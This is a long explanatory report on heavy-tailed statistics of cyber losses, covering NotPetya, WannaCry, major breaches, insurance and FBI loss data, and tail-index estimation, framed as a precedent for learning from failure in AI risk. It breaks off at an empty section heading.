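# Heavy-tailed cyber losses and systemic cyber events as a precedent for AI risk

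## What is a heavy-tailed loss, and why does it matter for learning from failure?

A cyber incident is an event that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. In a data breach, outsiders obtain an organisation's private records. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key, while destructive malware wipes them permanently. An outage takes a service offline and can result from an attack or a faulty update. Fraud, such as an email that tricks a clerk into paying a criminal's invoice, usually counts too. Most incidents cost their victims fairly little, but a few have cost billions of dollars. Statisticians call this pattern heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values occur far more often than a bell curve would allow, so a few events can dominate the total. The pattern matters to insurers, who have to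 price the risk, and to anyone who hopes to manage a technology, including AI, by correcting its failures as they happen.

### Incidents and losses

Not every cyber incident is malicious. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, separate malicious incidents from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosures, and treat a firm's own misuse of customer data as a separate category. In its *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered limiting "cyber incident" to malicious acts but kept the broad meaning because most financial authorities already used it. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, say that taxonomies of cyber harm are not fully compatible, so two databases may count different things.

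The victim of a cyber incident pays to investigate and to restore its systems, and it loses business while they are down. It may also owe money to customers whose data leaked, and fines to regulators. The economic loss is the sum of all this over everyone affected. The insured loss is only the part that insurers pay. Verizon's *2026 breach impact study* (2026), for instance, counts what insurers have paid on closed claims plus what they have set aside for open ones. Eling and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of cyber losses are uninsured.

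Analysts describe losses by frequency, the number of loss events in a period, and severity, the cost of each event. Frequent, modest losses that firms and insurers expect every year are called attritional losses. They account for most loss events but very little of the total cost. In Advisen, a commercial database of publicly reported incidents, Eling and colleagues found 2,476 malicious incidents since 2001 with a known financial loss. The median loss was $150,000, and three quarters of the incidents cost less than about $1.1 million, but the mean was $17.8 million. Given these figures, the cheaper three quarters accounted for less than 2% of the total loss. The sample is limited because fewer than one in twenty malicious incidents had a recorded loss, and expensive incidents probably leave more of a public trace than cheap ones.

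Losses vary partly because victims differ in size. In the insurance claims behind NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) reports that the median loss from a security incident rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million. The median describes the typical incident, and it would be the same whether the worst loss in the sample were $100 million or $100 billion.

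### From height to wealth

Human height is the standard example of a quantity without a heavy tail. The tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8 (Newman, 2005, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*). The populations of American towns do have a heavy tail, and the largest town has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest.

Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates the difference with height and wealth. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most probable explanation is that each is 2.05 metres tall. If they have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is closer to $35,999,000 and $1,000 than to $18 million each. So one very unusual person usually accounts for an extreme total of wealth, while an extreme total of height usually takes several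 moderately unusual people.

The usual model for quantities like wealth is the power law, or Pareto, distribution. Take a class of losses with a floor of m dollars. The chance that a loss exceeds x is then

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

where the exponent α (alpha) is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α at 3, losses above $10 million are a thousand times rarer than losses above $1 million. With α at 1 they are ten times rarer, and with α at 0.7 only five times. Few real quantities follow the formula over their whole range, so researchers normally fit it above some threshold and speak of a power law tail. Notation is a trap here. Many papers report the inverse of the tail index, ξ = 1/α, and Newman's exponent is the tail index plus one.

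The average loss is finite, and so meaningful, only if α exceeds 1. We can see why by sorting losses into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on. When α is 1, each band has a tenth as many events as the band below it, but the events are ten times as large, so every band adds the same amount to the average. The formula has no top band, so the sum grows without limit. When α is 1.5, each band adds only about a third as much as the one below it, and the sum is finite. When α is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below it, and the sum again grows without limit. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is finite only if α exceeds 2, because it averages squared deviations, which grow faster than the losses themselves.

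Newman explains that any sample of losses from a distribution with an infinite mean still has a finite average, but that this average is no guide to what the next sample's will be. More data does not help in the usual way. When α is 0.7, a record ten times as long typically has an average 2.7 times as high, because it has had more chances to include an extremely large loss.

### How much the largest events hold

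For α above 1, a short calculation gives the share of the total that sits in the top fraction p of events. Losses above x make up (m/x)^α of the events and (m/x)^(α−1) of the money. Eliminating x leaves

share of the total = p^(1 − 1/α)

The familiar 80/20 rule is one case of this formula. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) stresses that only one exponent produces it. The tail index is then about 1.16, and the top 1% hold just over half of the total.

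When the tail index α is below 1, the formula no longer applies, because the total depends heavily on the size of the largest event. Instead, in large samples the ratio of the total to the largest event averages 1/(1−α), a result that *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) credits to Bingham and Teugels. With α at 0.9, the total is on average ten times the largest event, and with α at 0.7, only 3.3 times. This average does not grow with the number of events, so even among a million losses with α at 0.7, the largest would on average make up at least 30% of the total.

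| Tail index α | Share of the total held by the top 1% | Average ratio of the total to the largest event, large samples | Chance that a loss above the old record is at least double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | grows with the sample | 13% |
| 1.5 | 22% | grows with the sample | 35% |
| 1.1 | 66% | grows with the sample | 47% |
| 0.9 | approaches 100% | 10 | 54% |
| 0.7 | approaches 100% | 3.3 | 62% |

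A related theorem in *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) shows that, for every tail index below 2, an extraordinarily large total is mainly due to one event. So even when the mean is finite, most of the losses in a terrible year will usually come from one event.

Tail indices this low are fairly common. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents. Estimates for cyber losses fall both above and below 1, and researchers disagree about which are right.

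The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Its mean is always finite, and far enough out its tail falls faster than any power law. But a lognormal with a high variance behaves much like a very heavy-tailed distribution, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. A lognormal with the same median and mean as the malicious incidents in the Advisen data would have quartiles of about $0.02 million and $1.2 million, very near the actual $0.02 million and $1.1 million. The top 1% of its events would account for 78% of total losses. This match in the middle of the data is no evidence about the far end, where the lognormal and the power law diverge and there are hardly any observations.

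### Real losses have a ceiling

The world has a finite amount of money, so neither a real loss nor the average of real losses can be infinite. Chen and Wang argue for using models with an infinite mean anyway, because they often fit the data better and because the results of a bounded model vary with the bound and may be misleading.

If losses follow a power law with α at 0.7, a floor of $1 million and a cap of $10 billion, the mean loss is about $35 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion raises the mean to about $145 million. The median is roughly $2.7 million with either cap or with none. Even without a cap, only about one loss in 630 would exceed $10 billion, so someone with a few hundred observations could easily have seen nothing to distinguish the two caps, although the mean is about four times as high under the larger one. With α at 1.5, the same change in the cap moves the mean from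 $2.97 million to $3.00 million.

These figures assume that losses above the ceiling never happen. If they do happen but count only up to the ceiling, as with a firm that can lose no more than it owns, the means become about $50 million and $208 million. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) objects to abrupt cut-offs and proposes a smooth bound, which gives lower averages. The choice of method matters, but the fourfold difference comes from the ceiling. In practice, "infinite mean" means that the average depends on the size of the largest possible loss, which the loss record rarely shows.

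The upper limit on losses is easier to find in some fields than in others. A war, for example, cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied that limit to 565 armed conflicts over two thousand years, whose death tolls at first appear to have an infinite mean. With the limit, they estimated a true mean at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record. Cyber losses have no similarly obvious limit, at least above the level of a single firm.

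### Learning from failure

People manage most technologies by trial and error. They put something into use, watch it fail, and fix what failed. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates hazards such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals, report that social scientists generally regard trial and error as necessary in any complex decision, because so much is uncertain at the outset that errors are bound to occur. There is also a good argument for welcoming small errors, because they do little harm and reveal dangers that nobody had thought of. A rule that forbade every trial until someone had proved it safe would prevent people from learning this way.

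The argument requires each failure to be survivable, so that somebody is left to apply the lesson. It also requires past failures to be informative about future ones, or the lesson will be wrong. Morone and Woodhouse list practical obstacles to learning from failure: errors with catastrophic or irreversible consequences, errors that take decades to show (persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate), and sources of error too numerous to watch.

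A loss is ruinous if the affected firm, sector or society cannot recover from it. Others may survive the same loss, so one firm's ruin may be a lesson for its competitors. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, makes the same distinction between "endurable" and "terminal" risks. He argues that human attitudes to danger come from long experience with disasters that humanity as a whole could endure, from car accidents to world wars. Humanity would have no opportunity to learn from a disaster that ended it.

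Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, add that small chances of ruin accumulate. A gamble with one chance in ten thousand of ruin looks reasonable once, but repeating it ten thousand times brings the chance of ruin to 63%. From this they conclude that cost-benefit analysis has no place where ruin is possible at a global scale. That conclusion is more doubtful, because the arithmetic assumes that the danger is the same at every repetition. If people halve it each time, the total chance never reaches two in ten thousand. Treating ruin as infinitely bad would also rule out nearly any action that could conceivably lead to disaster, which is why the paper restricts its principle to harm that is both systemic and irreversible.

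Heavy-tailed losses make survival harder to count on because ruin is more likely to come from one event, possibly the first serious one. Ruin from thin-tailed losses takes a run of bad events, so a firm has time to change course after the first few. Heavy tails are a particular problem for insurers, who rely on many separate losses averaging out. The averaging also fails if the losses are not separate. A systemic cyber event is a single cause, malicious or accidental, that harms many organisations at once through shared technology or dependence on one another. Insurers call the resulting pile of claims accumulation. Taleb and colleagues argue that such interdependence between organisations is itself a source of heavy tails, because a local shock can cascade.

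Still, a heavy tail does not make ruin inevitable, because the largest possible loss may be less than the affected group can bear. This limit does not protect a single firm, which can lose everything it has. A whole economy might easily be able to absorb the largest possible cyber loss, but we cannot determine this from the tail index alone.

The tail affects what past failures can teach about future ones. If the process that produces losses doesn't change over time, the next thousand losses have an even chance of including one larger than any of the last thousand, whatever the tail. The tail determines how much larger that loss is likely to be. With α at 3, a loss that beats the old record has one chance in a thousand of being at least ten times as large. With α at 0.7, it has one chance in five. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the example of engineers who build a levee to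 withstand the worst flood on record, though that flood was itself worse than anything before it. Data breaches have also far exceeded earlier records. In 2007 the retailer TJX lost data on nearly 94 million payment cards, the largest recorded breach at the time. Yahoo's 2013 breach involved nearly 3 billion accounts, about thirty times as many.

Quiet periods mislead for the same reason. Under the 80/20 power law, about nine in ten events fall below the true mean, so a short record usually makes the risk look smaller than it is. Taleb and colleagues cite the calm decades before the 2008 financial crisis, which economists called the "great moderation" and which reassured people who relied on historical statistics.

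Even so, an analyst can learn from a heavy-tailed record by estimating the tail index, α, from moderately large losses and calculating the mean from the formula. This is more reliable than averaging the losses directly, but the result becomes very sensitive to α as α nears 1. With a floor of $1 million, the mean is $6 million if α is 1.2, $11 million if it is 1.1 and $21 million if it is 1.05. The method also assumes that the same process produces both medium-sized and giant losses.

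That assumption matters just as much to engineers, who focus more on causes than on averages. If the worst incidents start with the same unpatched software and stolen passwords as the small ones and only spread further, then fixing the causes of small incidents will prevent some large ones. But if the worst incidents have different causes, a firm could learn everything it can from its ordinary incidents and be no better prepared for the worst.

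The regulators whom Morone and Woodhouse studied took precautions instead of simply waiting for errors. They built in protections to limit the damage, often assumed the worst where they were uncertain, tested for hazards in advance and set priorities among the risks. Morone and Woodhouse found the American safety record surprisingly good and thought these strategies might explain it, but they also said that the country might have been lucky, or that some of the harm had yet to appear. If losses are heavy-tailed, these explanations are hard to tell apart, because such a process would often produce a few decades without a catastrophe anyway.

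## How much of all cyber loss comes from NotPetya, WannaCry and the largest breaches?

Two outbreaks of malicious software in 2017, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June, are the standard evidence that a few events dominate cyber losses. Common estimates are up to $4 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. Researchers have traced much smaller losses to particular victims, roughly $3.5 billion for NotPetya and $250 million for WannaCry. Even at the lower figure, NotPetya accounts for about a fifth of the known cost of the extreme events of 2015 to 2019. Its share of all cyber loss must be lower, but nobody can calculate it without a reliable total.

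### The two outbreaks

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that copied itself between computers without anybody opening a file, began to spread on 12 May 2017. It exploited a flaw in Windows using EternalBlue, a hacking tool from the US National Security Agency that a group called the ShadowBrokers had made public. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, so the great majority of machines were safe. According to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cyber Risk Outlook 2018* (2018), the worm infected about 300,000 computers in 150 countries, fewer than one in a thousand of those running Windows 8 or earlier. Some of the infected computers ran hospital scanners. Renault-Nissan halted production at factories in France and Britain, and petrol stations in China lost their payment systems.

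The worm largely stopped spreading within hours of its release. A British researcher had accidentally found a kill switch in the program, CBS News reported in *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017). The attackers typically asked for $300 per computer and collected less than $150,000 in all. No company that paid got its data back. The United States blamed North Korea in December 2017 and charged Park Jin Hyok in 2018, according to Adaptive Security, a security vendor.

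NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, hidden in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian companies use to file their taxes. It also displayed a ransom demand, but the demand was a hoax because it scrambled disks irreversibly. It spread through companies' internal networks using both EternalBlue and harvested passwords. About 80% of the infections were in Ukraine and Russia, including at Ukraine's central bank and the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl. It also reached multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. Nobody found a kill switch like WannaCry's, and the disruption ended only as victims rebuilt their systems. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military, as Axios reported in *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

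### Where $4 billion and $10 billion come from

Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, produced the $4 billion figure for WannaCry within days of the outbreak. CBS News presented it at the time as an estimate of potential costs, and added that other groups expected losses in the hundreds of millions. By September, Reinsurance News was crediting the figure to the security company Trend Micro instead, in *Total WannaCry losses pegged at $4 billion* (2017). A Reuters story from July 2017, which FF News carried as *Global Cyberattack could Spur $53 Billion in Losses*, gives Cyence's estimates as $8 billion for WannaCry and only $850 million for NotPetya, which is less than Merck alone turned out to have lost to NotPetya.

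Other estimates for WannaCry were lower. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) quotes the chief executive of KnowBe4, a security firm, who thought that downtime at large organisations had cost over $1 billion in the first four days. The Cambridge researchers, working with the catastrophe modelling company RMS, estimated direct costs and business disruption at around half a billion dollars in total. They also estimated losses of $3 billion to $6 billion for a hypothetical outbreak in which the attack came before Microsoft's patch and nobody triggered the kill switch. The popular figure is closer to that range than to their estimate for the actual attack.

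Spread over 300,000 computers, $4 billion comes to about $13,000 per machine, and $500 million to about $1,700. The worm mostly hit individuals, public bodies and small or medium-sized companies, so this rough division also makes the lower estimate easier to believe.

The $10 billion figure for NotPetya has a more authoritative source but no visible method. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) traces it to the White House and says it became the standard figure partly through popular media, citing a 2018 article in *Wired*. The White House's public statement of February 2018 referred only to "billions of dollars in damage", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June's NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018). Johansmeyer considers $10 billion the most credible estimate available, but the alternatives are weak. One that he lists, $8 billion, comes from an off-the-cuff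 remark he made at an insurance workshop.

### What the victims reported

Individual victims' losses can be used to check these totals, though some of these losses are also estimates. In England, WannaCry disrupted a third of hospital trusts and about 8% of general practices, and the National Health Service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts the cost at £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost patient care and £73 million in computer support.

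Nobody had collected data on either item. To value the lost care, officials assumed that the attack disrupted 1% of NHS activity for a week. For computer support during the attack, they assumed that each of 80 badly affected trusts needed five days of a specialist's time, which comes to only £0.5 million. The other £72 million or so is an estimate of the work that followed, based on each organisation's size and how badly the attack had disrupted it. The department calls these figures approximate. According to Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions*, researchers there later measured actual changes in hospital activity instead of assuming a percentage, but they had to leave out general practice because there were no data for it. At the exchange rates of the time, £92 million was about $120 million, which would be nearly a quarter of the Cambridge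 estimate for the whole world, or 3% of Cyence's first estimate.

NotPetya's losses are better documented because many of its victims were large companies that report their results to investors. Maersk put its loss at up to $300 million. FedEx, whose European subsidiary TNT Express was infected, first disclosed a loss of $300 million. *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, a July 2019 review by the insurance-data company Verisk, found that FedEx's cost had reached about $1 billion. Merck reported losses of $300 million a quarter for two quarters, and later tallies put its total at $1.3 billion. The French building materials company Saint-Gobain lost nearly $400 million.

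Early totals were therefore too low. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated in 2018 that NotPetya had cost $2.5 billion to $3 billion. Replacing its figures for Merck and FedEx with the later ones would add about $1.4 billion and bring the total to around $4 billion, which is still less than half the White House figure.

Insurers' losses from the two outbreaks differed even more. Verisk put the insured loss at $50 million to $60 million for WannaCry and more than $3 billion for NotPetya. Two claims made up over 80% of the NotPetya amount, and the rest was comparable to the insured loss from a bad hailstorm in one American state. About 85% of the insured loss fell on property policies that did not explicitly cover cyber attacks. Large companies are more likely to have insurance that covers lost production, so NotPetya's cost to the economy may not have been fifty times WannaCry's.

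### The 103 extreme events

Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) is the most useful attempt to compare the losses from these outbreaks with those from other large cyber incidents. Cyentia's researchers wanted about a hundred of the largest incidents from 2015 to 2019. The Advisen database had only 56 with publicly known losses of at least $20 million, so they added 47 data breaches that had each exposed at least 20 million records. They then searched company filings, public records and the press for costs, and found reasonable estimates for 74 of the 103 events.

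The 74 losses add up to $18 billion. The median is $47 million, and a little over a quarter of the events cost more than $100 million. Five cost $1 billion or more: Facebook ($5.1 billion), Experian ($2.0 billion), Equifax ($1.7 billion), Merck ($1.3 billion) and FedEx ($1.0 billion). Together they make up about 62% of the total. NotPetya, which appears in the study as nine separate events, accounts for $3.5 billion, or 19.5%. WannaCry accounts for $255 million, or 1.4%.

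These shares are of extreme losses only. Including the smaller recorded incidents would change them only slightly, because the least costly three quarters of malicious incidents in Advisen account for less than 2% of recorded losses. The 29 events without a loss estimate are a bigger problem. They must all be breaches that qualified by their number of records, because any event that qualified by its cost has an estimate. Some may have cost very little, because in several cases the records were exposed to outsiders but nobody is known to have taken them.

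The largest losses in dollars were rarely the most dangerous to the company. FedEx's loss equalled 1.4% of its annual revenue and Merck's 2.8%, while Equifax's equalled 48%. About one loss in seven exceeded the victim's annual revenue, and these fell mainly on small firms, several of them in cryptocurrency. Even among these extreme losses, fewer than 5% of events ended in bankruptcy, and fewer than 5% ended with the organisation disappearing.

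Many of the giant losses in the study had ordinary causes. Stolen passwords and similar attacks on login details played a part in 46 events, which cost $10 billion in total. Known software flaws for which a patch existed played a part in 22 events, which cost about $8 billion. The two categories overlap. Cyentia concludes that faster patching might have avoided nearly half of all the costs. That is optimistic, since an attacker who finds one route closed may try another, and NotPetya had several. The attackers were less ordinary. Groups linked to governments were responsible for about one event in five but 43% of the losses. Their median loss per event was $114 million, compared with $30 million for organised criminals.

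### Why the totals fall so far below the popular ones

Cyentia's figures for the two outbreaks add up only the extreme events in its study, and Cyentia warns that they leave out the rest of each outbreak's cost. This omission matters most for WannaCry. An outbreak that cost 10,000 organisations $50,000 each would do $500 million of damage, but each loss would be far below the $20 million threshold.

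NotPetya's costs were more concentrated. Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Maersk and the food company Mondelez account for about $3.2 billion of the $3.5 billion. If the true total was $10 billion, losses outside the $3.5 billion must come to about $6.5 billion. Some of that is plausible, because the malware disrupted more than 30 international companies and many Ukrainian organisations. The security firm ESET, cited by Axios, placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine, and losses there would seldom appear in the Western company reports that Cyentia used. But the $6.5 billion is inferred from the total, and no list of victims supports it.

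Press estimates also tend to be high. For 20 of its events, Cyentia could compare the loss reported in the media with the loss the company reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the company's figure was usually smaller. Companies have reasons to understate their losses, but they also face penalties for misleading investors.

### What counts as an event, and as a loss

The largest loss in the study is Facebook's $5.1 billion from the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an app developer passed users' data to a political consultancy. Nearly all of it was a $5 billion penalty from the US Federal Trade Commission for violating users' privacy. This is an unusual cyber loss because nobody broke into Facebook's systems or shut them down. The company lost the money, but for the economy as a whole the penalty was a transfer from shareholders to the government. Stolen money is also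 a transfer, and most tallies include it. A stronger reason to exclude Facebook's loss is that a regulator decided the size of the penalty, so it reveals little about how much damage a technical failure can do.

The number of events also depends on how they are defined. Cyentia counts each victim as a separate event, so Merck and FedEx are two events, although the same malware struck both on the same day. That makes sense for a company estimating its own risk. An insurer worried about accumulation, or anyone asking how much damage a single cause can do, would count NotPetya as one event. The table shows how the results change, including when the popular estimates replace Cyentia's figures for the two outbreaks.

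| How the losses are counted | Events of $1 billion or more | Their share of the total | NotPetya's share | WannaCry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each victim separately, as in the study | 5 | 62% | 19.5% | 1.4% |
| Each outbreak as one event | 4 | 68% | 19.5% | 1.4% |
| Each victim separately, without Facebook | 4 | 47% | 27% | 2% |
| Each outbreak as one event, without Facebook | 3 | 56% | 27% | 2% |
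| Each outbreak as one event, with NotPetya at $10 billion and WannaCry at $4 billion | 5 | 81% | 35% | 14% |

A handful of events account for around half of the losses or more in every row, so that result is fairly robust. The estimate of WannaCry's share isn't robust because it depends almost entirely on whether one accepts the Cyence model.

NotPetya looks smaller when compared with a longer list of past attacks. Johansmeyer disputes the White House's claim that it was "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" (Sobczak, *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia*, 2018). He has compiled 24 attacks since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, and only 14 of them were smaller than NotPetya. An earlier version of the list, in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, puts NotPetya at $11.9 billion after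 inflation, about 30% below the average. A later count gives $326.4 billion for all such events from 1998 to 2024, of which NotPetya would be less than 4%.

Email worms from the early 2000s dominate this history, but their costs are even less certain. In Verisk's list of twelve major events, Mydoom (2004) and Sobig (2003) account for $75 billion of the roughly $119 billion total. Johansmeyer reports finding 93 estimates for his 24 events, but ten events had either a single estimate or several identical ones, and many figures came from popular articles that listed famous viruses without explaining the costs. The worms also caused no meaningful insured losses, although few companies had suitable insurance at the time. NotPetya may not be the costliest attack in history, but the evidence for its cost is much better than for the other largest attacks.

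### Equifax and later events

The Equifax breach is the clearest case of a very large loss at one company. It eventually cost Equifax $1.7 billion, including the response, lawsuits and new security spending, and it led the rating agency Moody's to lower its outlook for the company in 2019. In 2017 intruders used a flaw in a common web application to take 15.2 million British records and the records of an estimated 143 million Americans, including dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The flaw had been public since March of that year, but Equifax was slow to fix it and then waited more than a month to disclose the theft.

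Cyentia found that events with signs of a bungled response had a median cost of $109 million, compared with $39 million for the rest. Poor handling may well raise costs, but expensive breaches also attract more scrutiny, which uncovers mistakes. The next largest breaches in the study were British Airways at $715 million and Marriott at $432 million.

Losses on this scale have continued. UnitedHealth has probably reported the largest single-company loss since then, a 2024 cost of about $3 billion from the ransomware attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare. That is nearly as much as all of NotPetya's victims in Cyentia's study lost together. In 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from many organisations at once. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* gives about $1 billion as a realistic cost, based on private conversations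 with insurance executives. In August 2025 an incident at Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production and affected the wider British economy, according to Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). *A Tale of Two Tails* describes a 2026 edition of Cyentia's extreme-event study as forthcoming. Until it appears, there is no equally careful total for the years since 2019.

### Comparison with everyday cybercrime

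If giant events dominated all cyber loss, they should cost far more than a year of ordinary crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) allows a rough test. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that, or about 85%. The largest category was investment scams, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending money to the wrong account, cost just over $3 billion.

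At that rate, everyday cybercrime reported to the FBI costs as much every two months as Cyentia's total for NotPetya. The White House's higher NotPetya estimate of $10 billion is less than half of a year's reported losses, and half a billion dollars for WannaCry is about nine days' worth. Business email compromise alone costs nearly as much each year as Cyentia's NotPetya total.

These losses are also spread across tens of thousands of victims, and no single complaint changes the national figure much. The average investment scam in the FBI's figures cost about $118,000 and the average business email compromise about $123,000. For many victims the loss must have been devastating, and people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion across all types of crime.

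The comparison was less lopsided when NotPetya happened. People reported losses of about $1 billion to the FBI in 2015 and $4.2 billion in 2020. If losses grew steadily between those years, the total for 2015 to 2019 would be around $10 billion, compared with $18 billion for Cyentia's extreme events, or $13 billion without Facebook. By this rough estimate, about a hundred events cost more than all the losses reported to the FBI over the same period. But the totals cover different populations, since Cyentia's companies came from all over the world. Both are also incomplete, and part of the later rise in the FBI's figures may come from people becoming more willing to report.

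The FBI's total for ransomware is nearly useless because it evidently misses most of the losses. The bureau received 3,611 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of just $32 million, or about $9,000 each. It calls the loss rate "artificially low". Its figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside help with recovery, some victims report no amount, and cases reported directly to an FBI field office don't count. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) puts the average ransomware loss among clients of the insurance broker Willis at $5.3 million, and the largest at now over $500 million. Large companies are probably overrepresented among those clients, but their average loss is nearly 600 times the FBI's.

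Insurance claims give a better idea of how business losses are distributed. Among the American claims from 2019 to 2025 that Verizon analysed, the median loss was $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000 and one in forty exceeded $5 million. Verizon's researchers withhold the average because they fear people would quote nothing else, but they say it runs to seven figures. With an average of at least $1 million, the smaller 90% of claims can make up at most 41% of total losses, even if the lower half were all $83,000 and the rest were all $920,000. The largest tenth must therefore make up at least 59%, and probably much more.

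Large claims therefore dominate what insurers pay businesses, but this does not mean that a few famous events do. The top tenth of nearly 25,000 claims is about 2,500 claims, most of which never made the news. Insurers' records also largely miss the frauds against individuals that make up so much of the FBI's total. It is fair to say that a few events dominate the known extreme losses of large organisations, but this does not describe cybercrime as most victims experience it.

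### Why the trillions do not help

One way to estimate NotPetya's share would be to divide its cost by the global cost of cybercrime, which many estimates put at trillions of dollars a year. The best-known estimate comes from the market research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, which put the cost at $3 trillion in 2015 and projected $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. NotPetya's $10 billion would be about 0.3% of the 2015 figure.

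That percentage means very little. The 2025 figure is a projection that assumes losses grow 15% a year, not a sum of recorded losses. It also covers much more than the documented cost of NotPetya does, including stolen intellectual property and harm to reputations. Cyentia looked for these costs in its 103 events but found none from damaged reputations or lost competitive advantage that it could attribute and measure. Such harm may be real, but including it only in the denominator understates every event's share.

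Heavy tails also make global totals less reliable when researchers scale them up from a sample. If they survey 1,000 companies to represent 6 million, each answer stands for 6,000 companies, so one reported loss of $10 million adds $60 billion to the estimate. If the sample misses the rare large losses, the estimate is far too low. Either way, the total depends on a few answers that researchers may not have checked.

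The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if costs elsewhere were proportional, the global total would be roughly $230 billion to $440 billion, at most about a seventh of the $3 trillion figure. NotPetya's losses would equal 3% to 6% of the US estimate for 2016 if they were $3.5 billion, and 9% to 18% if they were $10 billion, though much of the damage fell outside the United States.

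## How heavy is the tail of cyber losses?

Most published estimates put the tail index of cyber losses a little below 1, which would make the mean loss infinite. But the uncertainty ranges of the main estimates for dollar losses also include values above 1, and a lognormal distribution, whose mean is always finite, fits the same data about as well as a power law. Choosing one distribution over the other hardly changes the estimated probability of losses up to about $1 billion, but it changes the probability of losses above $100 billion more than fortyfold. The databases contain no losses that large.

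### How to estimate a tail index

A researcher first chooses a threshold and sets aside every loss below it. The most common next step is the Hill estimator, named after the statistician who published it in 1975. It uses a simple property of the power law: if we divide each loss by the threshold and take the natural logarithm, the results average 1/α. The estimate is therefore the number of losses above the threshold divided by the sum of their logarithms:

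α = k / [ln(x₁/t) + ln(x₂/t) + … + ln(xₖ/t)]

Here t is the threshold and x₁ to xₖ are the k losses above it. The threshold is usually the largest of the remaining recorded losses.

The alternative is to rank the losses from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to the logarithms of rank and size:

ln(rank − ½) = a − α ln(size)

The slope of the line gives α, and the constant a only sets its height. Subtracting a half from each rank corrects a small-sample bias.

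Suppose a database holds ten losses: $100 million, $50 million, $30 million, $20 million, $15 million, $10 million, $4 million, $1.5 million, $500,000 and $100,000. With the threshold at $10 million, the five losses above it are 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1.5 times as large as the threshold. The logarithms of these ratios add up to 6.11, so the Hill estimate is 5/6.11, or 0.82. The regression on the six largest losses gives 1.03. The Hill estimate therefore implies an infinite mean and the regression a finite one, although both use the same six losses.

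The choice of threshold changes the estimate even more. Raising it to $20 million leaves three losses and gives a Hill estimate of 1.02, while lowering it to $100,000 brings in nine losses and gives 0.22. With a high threshold, so few losses remain that the estimate depends mostly on chance. A low threshold adds ordinary losses that do not follow a power law. The standard error is roughly the Hill estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses used. For the five losses above $10 million it is 0.37, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5.

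In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2023), Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues applied several estimators of α to all the recorded losses in each American industry, starting from the smallest. In the information industry, the smallest loss was $1 and one estimate of α was 0.09, which would imply that 15% of losses exceed $1 billion. The median of the industry's 668 losses was about $38,000, and the largest was $5 billion. Without a real threshold, estimates like this mostly reflect the small losses, so they are not reliable tail indices.

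### Estimates from breaches, losses and ransoms

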